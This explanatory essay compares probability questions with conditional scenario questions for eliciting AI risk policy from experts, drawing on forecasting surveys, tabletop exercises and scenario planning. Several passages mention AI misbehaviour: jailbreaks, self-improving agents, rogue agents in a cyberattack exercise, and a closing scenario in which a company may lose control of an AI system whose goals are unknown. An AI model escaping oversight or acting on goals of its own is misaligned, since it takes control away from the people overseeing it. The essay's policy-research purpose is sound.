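# Conditional scenario questions for eliciting AI risk policy from experts

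## Two ways to ask experts about an AI risk

Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgments in a structured way so that others can compare, combine and act on them. Governments and research institutes use it when there are too few past events to answer a question from their frequency. This is the case for many risks from artificial intelligence (AI), because the feared event has not yet happened and the systems that might cause it change within months. A ministry or central bank seeking advice on such a risk typically recruits a few dozen people who know the technology or the threatened sector and questions them in a survey or workshop.

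The *organiser*, whoever picks the scenarios and words the questions, can ask experts about an AI risk in two basic ways. With a *probability question*, the organiser asks how likely a stated event is. With a *conditional scenario question*, the organiser tells the experts to assume a stated scenario, called the *hypothesis*, and asks what to do about it. Both take up experts' scarce time, so an organiser who wants policy proposals has reason to care which question yields better ones.

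### One event, four questions

In one invented scenario, an AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one) halts a country's national payment system for a week in 2028. Banks cannot settle what they owe one another, wages do not arrive, and shops eventually stop taking cards.

The event is invented but plausible. Aldasoro and Desai (2026), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, have already examined how far generative AI models can help manage cash during the day in wholesale payment systems, the networks banks use to pay each other. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports that in a survey of 25 central banks, 92% said offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited. The invented outage lasts seven days, compared with one day in that headline.

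An organiser can turn this event into four kinds of question. The specimen answers below are as invented as the event.

| Type | Wording | Specimen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability question | How likely is it that an AI agent will halt the national payment system for at least seven days during 2028? | 1% |
| Conditional scenario question | Assume that in 2028 an AI agent has halted the national payment system for a week. What should the central bank do, and what should it have had in place beforehand? | By the end of 2027 it should oblige banks to let customers spend a fixed sum each week by card while offline, and should cover the losses itself. |
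| Conditional forecast | If an AI agent halts the payment system for a week in 2028, what share of households will be unable to buy food on the fifth day? | 30% |
| Policy-conditional forecast | If banks and shops already have to accept offline card payments, what share of households will be unable to buy food on the fifth day of such a halt? | 8% |

The 1% in the top row is an *unconditional forecast*, an estimate based on everything the forecaster believes, including what other people will do, with no assumption imposed. One expert may write 1% because AI agents seem too limited to stop a payment system. Another may write 1% because they think agents could stop one but trust the central bank to keep them out. A policy-maker would want to treat those two opinions very differently, but can't distinguish them from the number alone. A big advantage of this forecast is that everyone will know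 on 1 January 2029 whether the halt took place.

Experts answer a conditional scenario question in words, and later events do not prove the answers right or wrong. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes *tabletop exercises* that put this kind of question to senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these discussion games, players take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played Cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, which criminals were now exploiting for large-scale cyberattacks. The priorities the officials identified included the capacity to evaluate a model's risks without relying on its developer. Officials who found the scenario improbable could contribute as usefully as those who worried about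 it.

A *conditional forecast* is a probability or quantity estimated on the assumption that a stated condition holds. Either a model or a panel can produce one. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) models a cyberattack on one of the five banks that send the most payments. It estimates that the knock-on effects would disable 31% of the US wholesale payments network on an average day. If other banks reacted by hoarding cash, the payments forgone could exceed 2.5 times daily GDP. These figures are estimates of the damage from such an attack, not of its likelihood.

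In a *policy-conditional forecast*, the expert estimates how likely or large a harm would be if a stated policy were in force. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put three of the four types to a single panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% when the researchers added two safeguards to that scenario, in which AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

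A policy-conditional forecast is about as useful as a number from a panel can be, but the researchers had written both safeguards into the questions. Someone has to think of a measure before a panel can forecast its effects, and with a conditional scenario question, the experts do that.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. Ought, a research nonprofit that tried out pairs of conditional questions, warned that it is difficult to tell where the causality comes from. A forecaster who expects a government to order offline payments only after a string of smaller outages will consider a week-long halt more likely with the policy than without it, even though the policy causes no outages.

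### How much a measure helps, and how often

Suppose the panel on the payment system proposes the scheme for offline card payments and a rule that a person must approve any large payment before an AI agent makes it. Offline payments would make a week-long halt bearable but no less likely. The approval rule would reduce the chance of a halt but wouldn't help once one had begun. Both would cost money every year, whether or not a halt occurred.

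To choose between the two proposals or reject both, the central bank has to know how much each would help in the scenario and how likely the scenario is, because a measure helps only if the halt would otherwise cause damage. A measure that would rescue the country in a scenario that almost surely won't happen can be worth less than a modest improvement to an ordinary year. An organiser who has only the proposals can't tell whether they are worth their cost, and one who has only the probability doesn't know what to do about the risk. A rough probability is enough when a measure is cheap and the loss it guards against is very large.

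The two pieces of information can lead to quite different conclusions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' unconditional forecasts for the US economy stayed mostly close to existing trends. When asked to assume very rapid AI progress, a scenario they gave a 14% chance, they expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. They also forecast the effects of six policies, with and without that assumption. A finance ministry would find little reason to prepare if it saw only the unconditional figures, but might base its budget on an outcome the economists consider improbable if it saw only the rapid scenario.

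### Where the assumption comes from

The central method of *scenario planning* is to ask people to take an uncertain event as given, so that they prepare for several described futures instead of one predicted future. Herman Kahn began it in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, by laying out alternative paths to a nuclear war. Critics thought it wrong to reason about such a war in detail. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, replied that it might seem unthinkable or highly unlikely, "but it is not impossible", so planners had to learn what they could about it. Aligica, in *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*, explains that the planner provisionally treats an uncertain supposition as certain to see what follows. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, came across Kahn's approach and brought it into business. According to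 Wack (1985), *Scenarios*, Shell started to try scenarios in 1971, having come to see forecasts as "a dangerous substitute for real thinking" when the world might be about to change. Neither man attached probabilities to his scenarios. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, explains that Kahn's scenarios were strictly hypothetical, and that Wack thought numbers would make the stories look like forecasts.

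The *premortem* is a smaller tool that a team uses on its own plan. The team assumes that the plan has already failed and lists the reasons. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) contrasts this with the usual review, in which the leader asks what might go wrong. Klein favours the premortem largely because it encourages candour, since people who see a weakness in a plan often keep quiet while their colleagues are busy launching it. In one session an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired, which would be hard to say at a kickoff meeting. A bank supervisor might similarly find it easier to criticise an AI agent that the bank has already approved if the exercise assumes that the payment system has stopped. The premortem identifies causes of failure, but someone still has to turn them into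 measures.

Forecasters came to conditional questions separately and still ask for probabilities. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) announced a question format on the online forecasting platform Metaculus in which people forecast an event twice, first supposing that some other event happens and then that it does not. In the platform's example, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if Bing did not. Metaculus scores only the forecasts whose condition comes true, so if no AI agent halts the payment system in 2028, nobody will find out whether 30% was a good estimate for hungry households. Conditional forecasts can also make experts examine their own reasoning. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives the example of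 an expert who first puts an outcome at 10%, then estimates the chance of a related event and the chance of the outcome with and without it, and finds that these estimates together imply 13%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, experts linked such questions into networks about AI risk.

### What makes a proposal better

There are five criteria for comparing the proposals that different questions elicit. None of them measures whether a proposal would work, because nobody can observe that before the event it guards against happens.

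*Specificity* is how fully a proposal states who acts, what they do, when, at what trigger and at what cost. "Make payments more resilient" states none of these. A proposal that the central bank should cut off any AI agent whose payments triple within an hour, from January 2027, with a paid duty officer to carry it out, states nearly all of them. The trigger is easy to leave out, but it is important. In exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, officials without clear thresholds debated what they were facing when they should have been responding to it.

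The number and variety of proposals matter because an organiser can discard a bad idea but cannot choose one that nobody suggested. Variety matters more than number. A short list ranging from emergency cash in post offices to liability for the developers of AI agents gives the central bank more choice than twelve versions of a stricter licence for agents, even if half the proposals on the short list are poor.

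A third way to judge a proposal is whether it addresses the real problem, which even a precise proposal can fail to do. The payment example doesn't specify whose agent caused the halt. It might be a bank's own cash-management tool gone wrong or an intruder's weapon, and the remedies differ. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which a mock US National Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. An expert who fills such a gap without saying so may give an excellent answer to a question the organiser did not ask.

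Another criterion is whether a measure would be useful in several futures. Offline card payments would help after a flood, a power cut or a software fault, whereas a duty officer who watches AI agents would have nothing to do in any of these cases. This criterion often conflicts with specificity, because the more closely an expert fits a measure to one scenario, the less it helps if events go differently.

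Independence from the organiser is the extent to which the proposals contain something the organiser did not supply. Conditional scenario questions are more at risk of lacking it, because whoever writes the hypothesis decides what the experts will think about. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, observed that teams and executives gravitate towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which typically reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. In the AI Pathways workshop, which Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, the organisers wrote four pictures of the world in 2030 and asked experts which developments would lead to each. The experts could bring their own policy ideas, but a danger that fitted none of the four pictures was unlikely to be discussed. For the payment system, the central bank's staff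 can check independence by writing down the proposals they expect before the panel meets, then counting how many of the panel's proposals are missing from their list.

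## What the same experts say when asked both ways

Nobody seems to have run the cleanest test, which would randomly assign experts to one of the two questions and compare their proposals. Four exercises between 2024 and 2026 provide partial evidence, because in each the same group answered questions both with and without an assumption. The assumption changed the experts' numbers in all four, sometimes severalfold. In the one exercise that compared a list of policies, it hardly changed their ranking.

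### Threshold 2030

Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies AI scenarios, and Metaculus held the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. Thirty economists, AI policy specialists and professional forecasters attended. The organisers gave them three scenarios for AI in 2030 to take as given. In the mildest, AI systems were stronger versions of 2024 chatbots and still acted only on instructions. In the middle one, they outperformed people on 95% of well-defined tasks but needed oversight. In the most extreme, they outperformed people at all cognitive work and could take over nearly every human job.

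Attendees spent much of the first day writing more than 100 pages about the economy and society in each of the three worlds, setting aside their own views on how fast AI would improve. In the mildest world, they expected modest unemployment and lower pay in creative industries. In the extreme world, they described unemployment reaching 40% and governments providing a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to every adult).

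Metaculus also asked the attendees to forecast from their own beliefs, without any of the three descriptions. They expected global unemployment to rise by about 2% by 2030. They thought the number of programmers would fall by 9% and the number of physicians would grow by 6%, while workers' share of global income would stay about the same. On the second day the organisers had one side of the room argue that this share would rise and the other that it would fall, and opinion settled on little change.

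The same person can write a story with 40% unemployment and forecast a 2% increase without contradiction. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to do all cognitive work by 2030 will give that scenario little weight in a forecast. Many attendees also expected poor infrastructure and slow institutions to limit the use of AI, however capable it became. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, though, because 40% is at the high end of what attendees wrote, while 2% summarizes the whole group's forecasts.

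The conference produced few policy proposals. After two days the organisers concluded that there was plenty of research on what AI might do to economies and a severe shortage of concrete ideas about how to respond. That should discourage anyone who hopes that a vivid hypothesis will bring out proposals by itself. It is weak evidence against conditional scenario questions, however, because attendees spent their time describing imagined worlds, diagramming economic causes and effects, making forecasts and drafting more than eighty questions for future forecasters, rather than proposing policies. Basic income appeared in their stories as something governments would do, which a writer could predict while thinking it a mistake, so a finance ministry that wants advice has to ask for it explicitly.

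### Six policies, with and without rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, which included forecasts for six policies, also went to 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour, so the answers are more considered than those in most surveys.

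Everyone read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, automated researchers do years of work in months or less, and robots can cope with any home. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and the researchers warned that regulation or social norms might delay its use. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%.

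The economists forecast higher growth and unemployment under the rapid scenario, but the changes were much smaller than those in the Threshold stories. Their median forecast for economic growth to 2030 was 2.5% a year with no assumption and 3.3% under rapid progress. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 rose from 5% to 6%. The Threshold stories included 40% unemployment, although both groups had assumed AI that beats people at most or all cognitive work.

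Part of the explanation is that unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. The economists expected many people to stop looking, which lowers the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. But they forecast that participation in 2030 would fall by only about two percentage points more under rapid progress. The format of the answers probably mattered too. Experts can include a striking figure in a story, but the economists entered their numbers next to a chart of past values. The researchers mention *anchoring*, the influence of a number seen first on later judgments, as a possible reason the forecasts stayed so moderate.

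For the policies, the researchers asked what growth and participation would be in 2030 if the United States adopted none of the six by the end of 2026. They then asked the same question for each policy adopted alone, and repeated all the questions on the assumption of rapid progress. Respondents had to ignore the political conditions under which a government might adopt a policy, which guards against the confusion over causality that Ought warned about. The table gives the economists' median estimate of each policy's effect, in percentage points, and the share of economists who wanted the government to adopt it.

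| Policy | Annual growth, no assumption | Annual growth, rapid progress | Participation, no assumption | Participation, rapid progress | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 71.8% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.3% |
| Public programme to speed up AI, costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 55.8% |
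| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 37.4% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use for AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.5% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 13.7% |

Retraining and the job guarantee raise labor force participation twice as much under rapid progress. Both help people who lose their jobs, so they have a larger effect when AI displaces more people. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that the one-percentage-point increase from retraining equals about 2.76 million additional workers.

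The estimated effects of the other four policies hardly change. The six policies rank in the same order by effect on participation with and without the assumption. The job guarantee is first, retraining second and basic income last, with the remaining three at zero. The researchers also asked economists to rank occupations by expected job growth and found no statistically significant difference between the two cases, though the sample was small.

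The economists' median forecast was that unemployment insurance (UI) would have no net effect on participation, but their written reasons disagreed, especially under rapid AI progress. One warned that "richer UI slows re-entry just as the market is churning." Others thought the policy's whole value at such a time was that it kept people looking for a job when they might otherwise give up. These reasons are more useful than the median to someone redesigning the benefit, who could perhaps pay it for longer only to people who keep searching or retraining.

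Only the public AI programme scored higher when experts did not assume rapid progress. The gap is a tenth of a point and may be noise, but there is good reason to expect one. An economist wrote that the programme would raise growth by making the rapid scenario more likely, and experts who have already assumed that scenario cannot credit the programme with bringing it about. Similarly, once experts assume that an AI agent has halted the payment system, even a rule that would prevent many halts looks useless, unless the question also asks what the central bank should have had in place beforehand.

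The economists' support for the policies matched their forecasts loosely at best. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation the most, and supported it the least. They expected unemployment insurance to have no measurable effect, but 62.3% supported it, some because they thought it would make society more stable. The public's forecasts for growth and participation differed only modestly from the economists', yet 57.1% of the public wanted the job guarantee. An organiser who needs recommendations evidently can't infer them from forecasts of a policy's effects.

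Unfortunately, the researchers asked about support without any scenario. Economists said whether the government should adopt a basic income given everything they believed, including an 86% chance that progress would not be rapid. The researchers did not ask whether it should do so once progress had become rapid, although the survey covers nearly every other combination of question and assumption. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable in that case, which is again a prediction. The survey included an open question about what other policies to consider, also without a scenario, but the policy results cover only the six listed policies, and a ready-made list narrows what experts think of.

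### What the economists disagreed about

Two economists who give different forecasts for 2030 may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may agree about that and disagree about how such AI would affect the economy. An organiser needs to know which, because asking the economists to assume a given level of AI ability removes only the first disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute separated the two with a *variance decomposition*, which divides the total spread of a set of forecasts among its sources. The researchers first fitted a probability distribution to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, once for the unconditional case and once for rapid progress. Using the probability that the economist gave to rapid progress, they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is not rapid. They then pooled all the economists' distributions and applied the law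 of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is the outcome, such as growth in 2030, and S is the scenario. The first term on the right is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Each term splits again into individual economists' own uncertainty and the disagreement among economists. This gives four sources of spread, whose shares add up to 100% apart from rounding.

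| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

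The economists disagreed far more about the effects of a given level of AI than about which level to expect. The paper contrasts this with Cunningham's argument that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Most of the spread, however, comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen at a given level of AI, rather than from disagreement between economists.

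The bottom row is so small partly because of how the variance is calculated. With two scenarios, the variance between them is p(1 − p)d², where p is the average probability of rapid progress and d is the gap between the two expected outcomes. Since p is 0.14, p(1 − p) is only 0.12. The middle half of the economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and differences of that size contribute about 0.01 of the 0.12. Experts' probabilities for an unlikely scenario can therefore differ threefold without much effect on the spread of their overall forecasts.

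The researchers had low and high forecasts only for the unconditional case and for rapid progress, so they had to combine slow and moderate progress. Economists differed widely on how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of estimates running from 16.8% to 60%, and combining the two scenarios counts that difference as disagreement about economic effects. A rough calculation suggests this distorts the result only slightly. Median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were 2.0% and 2.6%, so even wide disagreement over which to expect would account for only about 2% of the total variance, out of the 16.1% in the table. The researchers also worry that respondents may have pictured different abilities under the word "rapid", but judging by the written reasons, they think this explains little.

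An organiser who tells economists to assume rapid AI progress and asks what the government should do has removed their disagreement about the pace of progress, which barely mattered, but not their larger disagreement about its economic effects. Under rapid progress, the economists' pooled forecast for labour force participation in 2050 runs from about 45% at the 10th percentile to about 65% at the 90th. Retraining might be a sensible response at 65%, but at 45% tens of millions of people would have left the workforce, and an expert who has that economy in mind will propose something else. Unless the organiser specifies an economy in the hypothesis or asks the experts which one they have in mind, their proposals will answer different questions.

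Economists in the survey who doubted that rapid progress would come did not play down its effects when asked to assume it. The researchers split respondents into halves by the probability they gave to rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, the upper half expected growth of 3.3% a year and the lower half expected 3.5%. Without that assumption, the upper half expected 2.6% and the lower half 2.2%. An organiser therefore has little reason to leave sceptics off the panel.

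### Epidemic risk and a condition that came true

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 2025 biosecurity panel put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. The researchers also asked how that figure would change with each of thirteen capabilities AI might have. If AI could match the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

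Most of the panel thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the researchers and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. The unconditional estimate of 0.3% therefore depended partly on a mistaken forecast of AI progress, and an official who had only that number would not have known which part to correct. The conditional estimate did not depend on when AI reached that level. Because the panel had answered both questions, the official could see that its estimate was five times higher if AI reached that level, without surveying the experts again.

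The estimated benefit of the safeguards also depends on the starting risk. Assuming that AI had spread a dangerous skill widely, the experts forecast that the safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That is a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or roughly nine-tenths of the rise that AI had caused. If the starting risk is 0.3%, no safeguard can reduce it by more than 0.3 points. An agency that judges the safeguards by the unconditional risk will therefore value them at no more than about a third of what they would be worth in the scenario they were designed for, and may well decide that they cost too much.

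### What forecasters said a result would mean, and what they did

Someone who puts a risk at 0.3% now and at 1.5% if AI passes a test is in effect committing to raise their estimate if AI passes. A laboratory trial later allowed researchers to compare such commitments with what forecasters did.

By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but this did not show that a beginner with an AI model could do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI had completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

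Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups are too small to settle which one forecasts better. The survey also didn't test views on what to do about the risk, so it doesn't show that virologists have less to offer there.

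The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same figure the earlier panel had given for a slightly narrower event. By then, o3 had met the condition under which the earlier panel had estimated 1.5%. The panels and the wording differed, so this is only a hint that experts may react less to an event they live through than to one they are told to assume.

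The trial allows a closer comparison. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how high they would put the outbreak risk if novices with AI succeeded at various rates. The median was 0.3% if only 5% succeeded, and 1.3% if half did. They also asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median risk in that case was 0.7%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the real results. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, but only 5.2% did. Their hypothetical answers implied that a drop from about 25% to about 5% should reduce the risk from 0.7% to 0.3%, more than halving it. The actual estimate fell by a third, and it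 had started much lower than the hypothetical answers would suggest for someone who expected 27%.

This comparison is rough because the 0.7% refers to newer models than those in the trial, and Parry and colleagues do not say which of the two surveys produced the 0.3% and 1.3%. Forecasters also had sensible reasons to change their estimates only a little. The trial tested models from mid-2025, while the question concerned 2028. Forecasters still expected AI to help novices more over time, and their median forecast of novices' success rate rose from 7% for a 2026 repeat of the trial to 11% for 2030. A quarter of the panel had started at 0.005% or below and could not lower their estimates by much. Forecasts of what novices could do in a laboratory, which are closer to what the trial measured, fell notably further than forecasts of an outbreak.

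The estimates in the second survey were also closer together. By then, forecasters had seen both the results and each other's answers, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the agreement.

### Which answers move, and which question to ask

In these panels, adding an assumption changed experts' numerical estimates, such as how many people would leave work, how likely an epidemic was or how much a safeguard would achieve. It changed economists' rankings of policies and occupations far less. A ministry that only needs to know which of several drafted policies to start with can probably ask once, without a scenario. If it has to set a budget, a reserve fund or the size of an emergency team, it needs the conditional estimate, because the unconditional one averages the emergency with many ordinary years.

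A probability question is useful for deciding whether to prepare for a risk at all, or which of several unrelated risks to fund first. The biosecurity panel's 0.3% shows how quickly the answer can go out of date when it depends on what AI can do. It therefore makes sense to add a few conditional forecasts tied to results that someone will observe, such as a model's score on a named test. The follow-up to the trial suggests that the government should also decide in advance how it will respond to those results, because nearly half of the experts may not change their minds when the results arrive.

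Policy-conditional forecasts suit a choice between measures that have already been drafted. They are worth collecting both with and without the scenario, because a measure that prevents the scenario looks better when the scenario isn't assumed, and a measure that limits the damage looks better when it is. The central bank would need estimates of how the approval rule for large payments would work before any halt and how the offline card scheme would work during one.

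None of this helps a government that has no measures to compare. In the survey of economists, the biosecurity study and the follow-up to the trial, experts rated policies or risks that the researchers had written. The Threshold attendees had more freedom, but used it to describe futures, as the organisers had asked. A conditional scenario question is still the natural way to get experts to propose measures, but the AI panels offer no direct evidence that it produces better ones than a probability question would.

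## Choosing which scenarios experts are told to assume

The right response to a halted payment system depends on whose AI agent caused the halt, so a central bank that tells its experts which cause to assume also determines much of what they will propose. Experts told to assume that the bank's own agent malfunctioned will probably propose tests and spending limits, while those told to assume a foreign attack will discuss intelligence sharing and sanctions. Asking about only one of these scenarios would leave the bank unprepared for the other.

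### Two axes and four stories

The two-axis method, the best-known method in scenario planning, builds four scenarios from two uncertainties. The organiser fixes a decision and a date, then lists what could turn out differently by that date. The organiser keeps the two uncertainties that matter most to the decision and are hardest to predict, and describes two opposite, plausible extremes for each. Combining these extremes gives the four scenarios. The organiser writes a short story of how the world reached each one, and the experts say what they would do there.

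For the payment system, the central bank might cross the cause of the halt with the number of firms that supply the agents:

| | One firm supplies nearly all banks | Many firms supply the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A faulty update stops every bank on the same morning | Agents from rival firms react to one another and hoard cash |
| Attack | An intruder gets into the supplier and through it into every bank | Intruders have to break into the banks one at a time |

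A panel that works through this grid will almost certainly propose a policy on suppliers, perhaps a cap on how many banks may depend on one firm. If the central bank had instead built the grid from the cause of the halt and the public's trust in the authorities, the same panel would have discussed bank runs and press conferences, and might never have mentioned suppliers.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute started their AI Pathways workshop in spring 2023 from two uncertainties of this kind. One was the speed of AI takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and with it whether one developer or several end up in front. The other was whether laboratories and countries cooperate or compete. The four stories of 2030 that the organisers wrote fit a grid roughly like this:

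| | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Slower change, or several developers | *The Pause Perdures*: society has decided to stop at systems not much stronger than GPT-4, and enforces the limit | *Accelerando, Diminuendo*: people hand more and more decisions to rival companies' systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply |
| Faster change, or one clear leader | *Gatekeeper*: a multinational non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals | *Crash on Takeoff*: in 2028 a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and by 2030 humanity is extinct |

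About twenty people took part, a mix of Metaculus's professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy. The group ranked the developments that the specialists thought would lead to each story. For the top twenty or so, they looked for policies the US government could adopt and steps the leading laboratories could take together. The organisers then wrote forecasting questions about these. Most were about how likely a policy would be if some event came first, or how likely a dangerous development would be with and without a policy.

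Participants were most hopeful about two measures. One would stop models from calling themselves through their application programming interface (API), the channel by which other software uses a model. The other would bar anyone in the United States from publishing a model above a set level of ability. The median forecast probability that AI agents would begin to improve the software around them was 90% without the API limits, 67% with them, and 60% with both measures. Five or six people answered each question on average, so the exact figures matter little.

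The set-up probably helped these two measures rank highest. The people who discussed software policy concentrated on self-improving agents, a worry that had spread in the previous month or so after the release of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early agent programs, so they judged software measures by their effect on that danger. For limits on computing power, the workshop instead forecast the number of leading developers. Participants put the chance of more than ten such developers in 2030 at 51% without the limits and 68% with them, which seems more like a side effect than a benefit. The group that looked into it still thought the limits would do more good than harm by slowing progress. Metaculus acknowledges that the number of developers was just the effect the workshop chose to examine. Participants might have favoured a different measure if they had judged them all by the same outcome.

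Two of the stories also include the kind of policy a government would want advice on. In *The Pause Perdures*, laws already hold AI back, and in *Gatekeeper*, a global agreement already works. Experts can say how the world might get there, but they can hardly say whether the agreement is a good idea when its success is part of the story.

### When two uncertainties are too few

Two axes leave out most of what could matter, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as more are added. If each uncertainty has two extremes, five uncertainties make 32 combinations and nine make 512. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at around four to six uncertainties. It cites Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which had five uncertainties. Some of these had more than two possible values, so there were 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield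 mostly considered one uncertainty at a time.

That shortcut has a drawback because uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would prefer very powerful AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, and to be easy to make safe. If it is easy to make safe, the same person may want it sooner. In payments, having a single supplier of agents makes accidents easier to prevent, since inspectors have only one product to examine, but it also makes attacks much easier to mount. An expert who considers suppliers and attackers separately could miss this.

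Organisers who want more than two uncertainties therefore generate many combinations and discard most of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how officials did this in 2023. They began with the 32 combinations of five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics). They checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty and added a scenario with new themes, *Augmented Growth*, to better balance risks and opportunities. They also excluded any UK government action from all five scenarios so that departments could use them to test policies. Organisers can easily copy that rule, which avoids the trouble with *Gatekeeper*.

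Discarding scenarios is partly a judgment about what the audience ought to worry about. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 uncertainties to nine, treated each as a yes-or-no matter and then removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Some of these decisions rest on an argument about cause and effect. The Centre assumed, for instance, that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could already speed up AI research. But it also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely, but because misuse scenarios are more relevant" to policy. Experts who assume the remaining scenarios will have many reasons to restrict downloadable models and few to make use of them. The Centre also left job losses out of the final nine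 because it saw them as a consequence of what AI can do, which makes the scenarios less suitable for a labour ministry than for a foreign ministry.

The Centre published its reasons for each of these choices, so readers can see which kinds of scenario the set favours. If an organiser presents only five finished scenarios, the panel cannot easily tell what was left out.

### One law in two scenarios

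*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed stories about advanced AI, contains an example of how much the choice of scenario matters. It considers legal liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause and so gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm.

In the Project's story, set in 2027, an invented American company called OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do its AI research fifty times faster, without knowing whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. A strict liability law passed in 2026 does not help much with this choice, because the threat of a lawsuit is minor compared with either outcome, and after a real loss of control there may be no court left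 to hear the case. The Project acknowledges that liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier.

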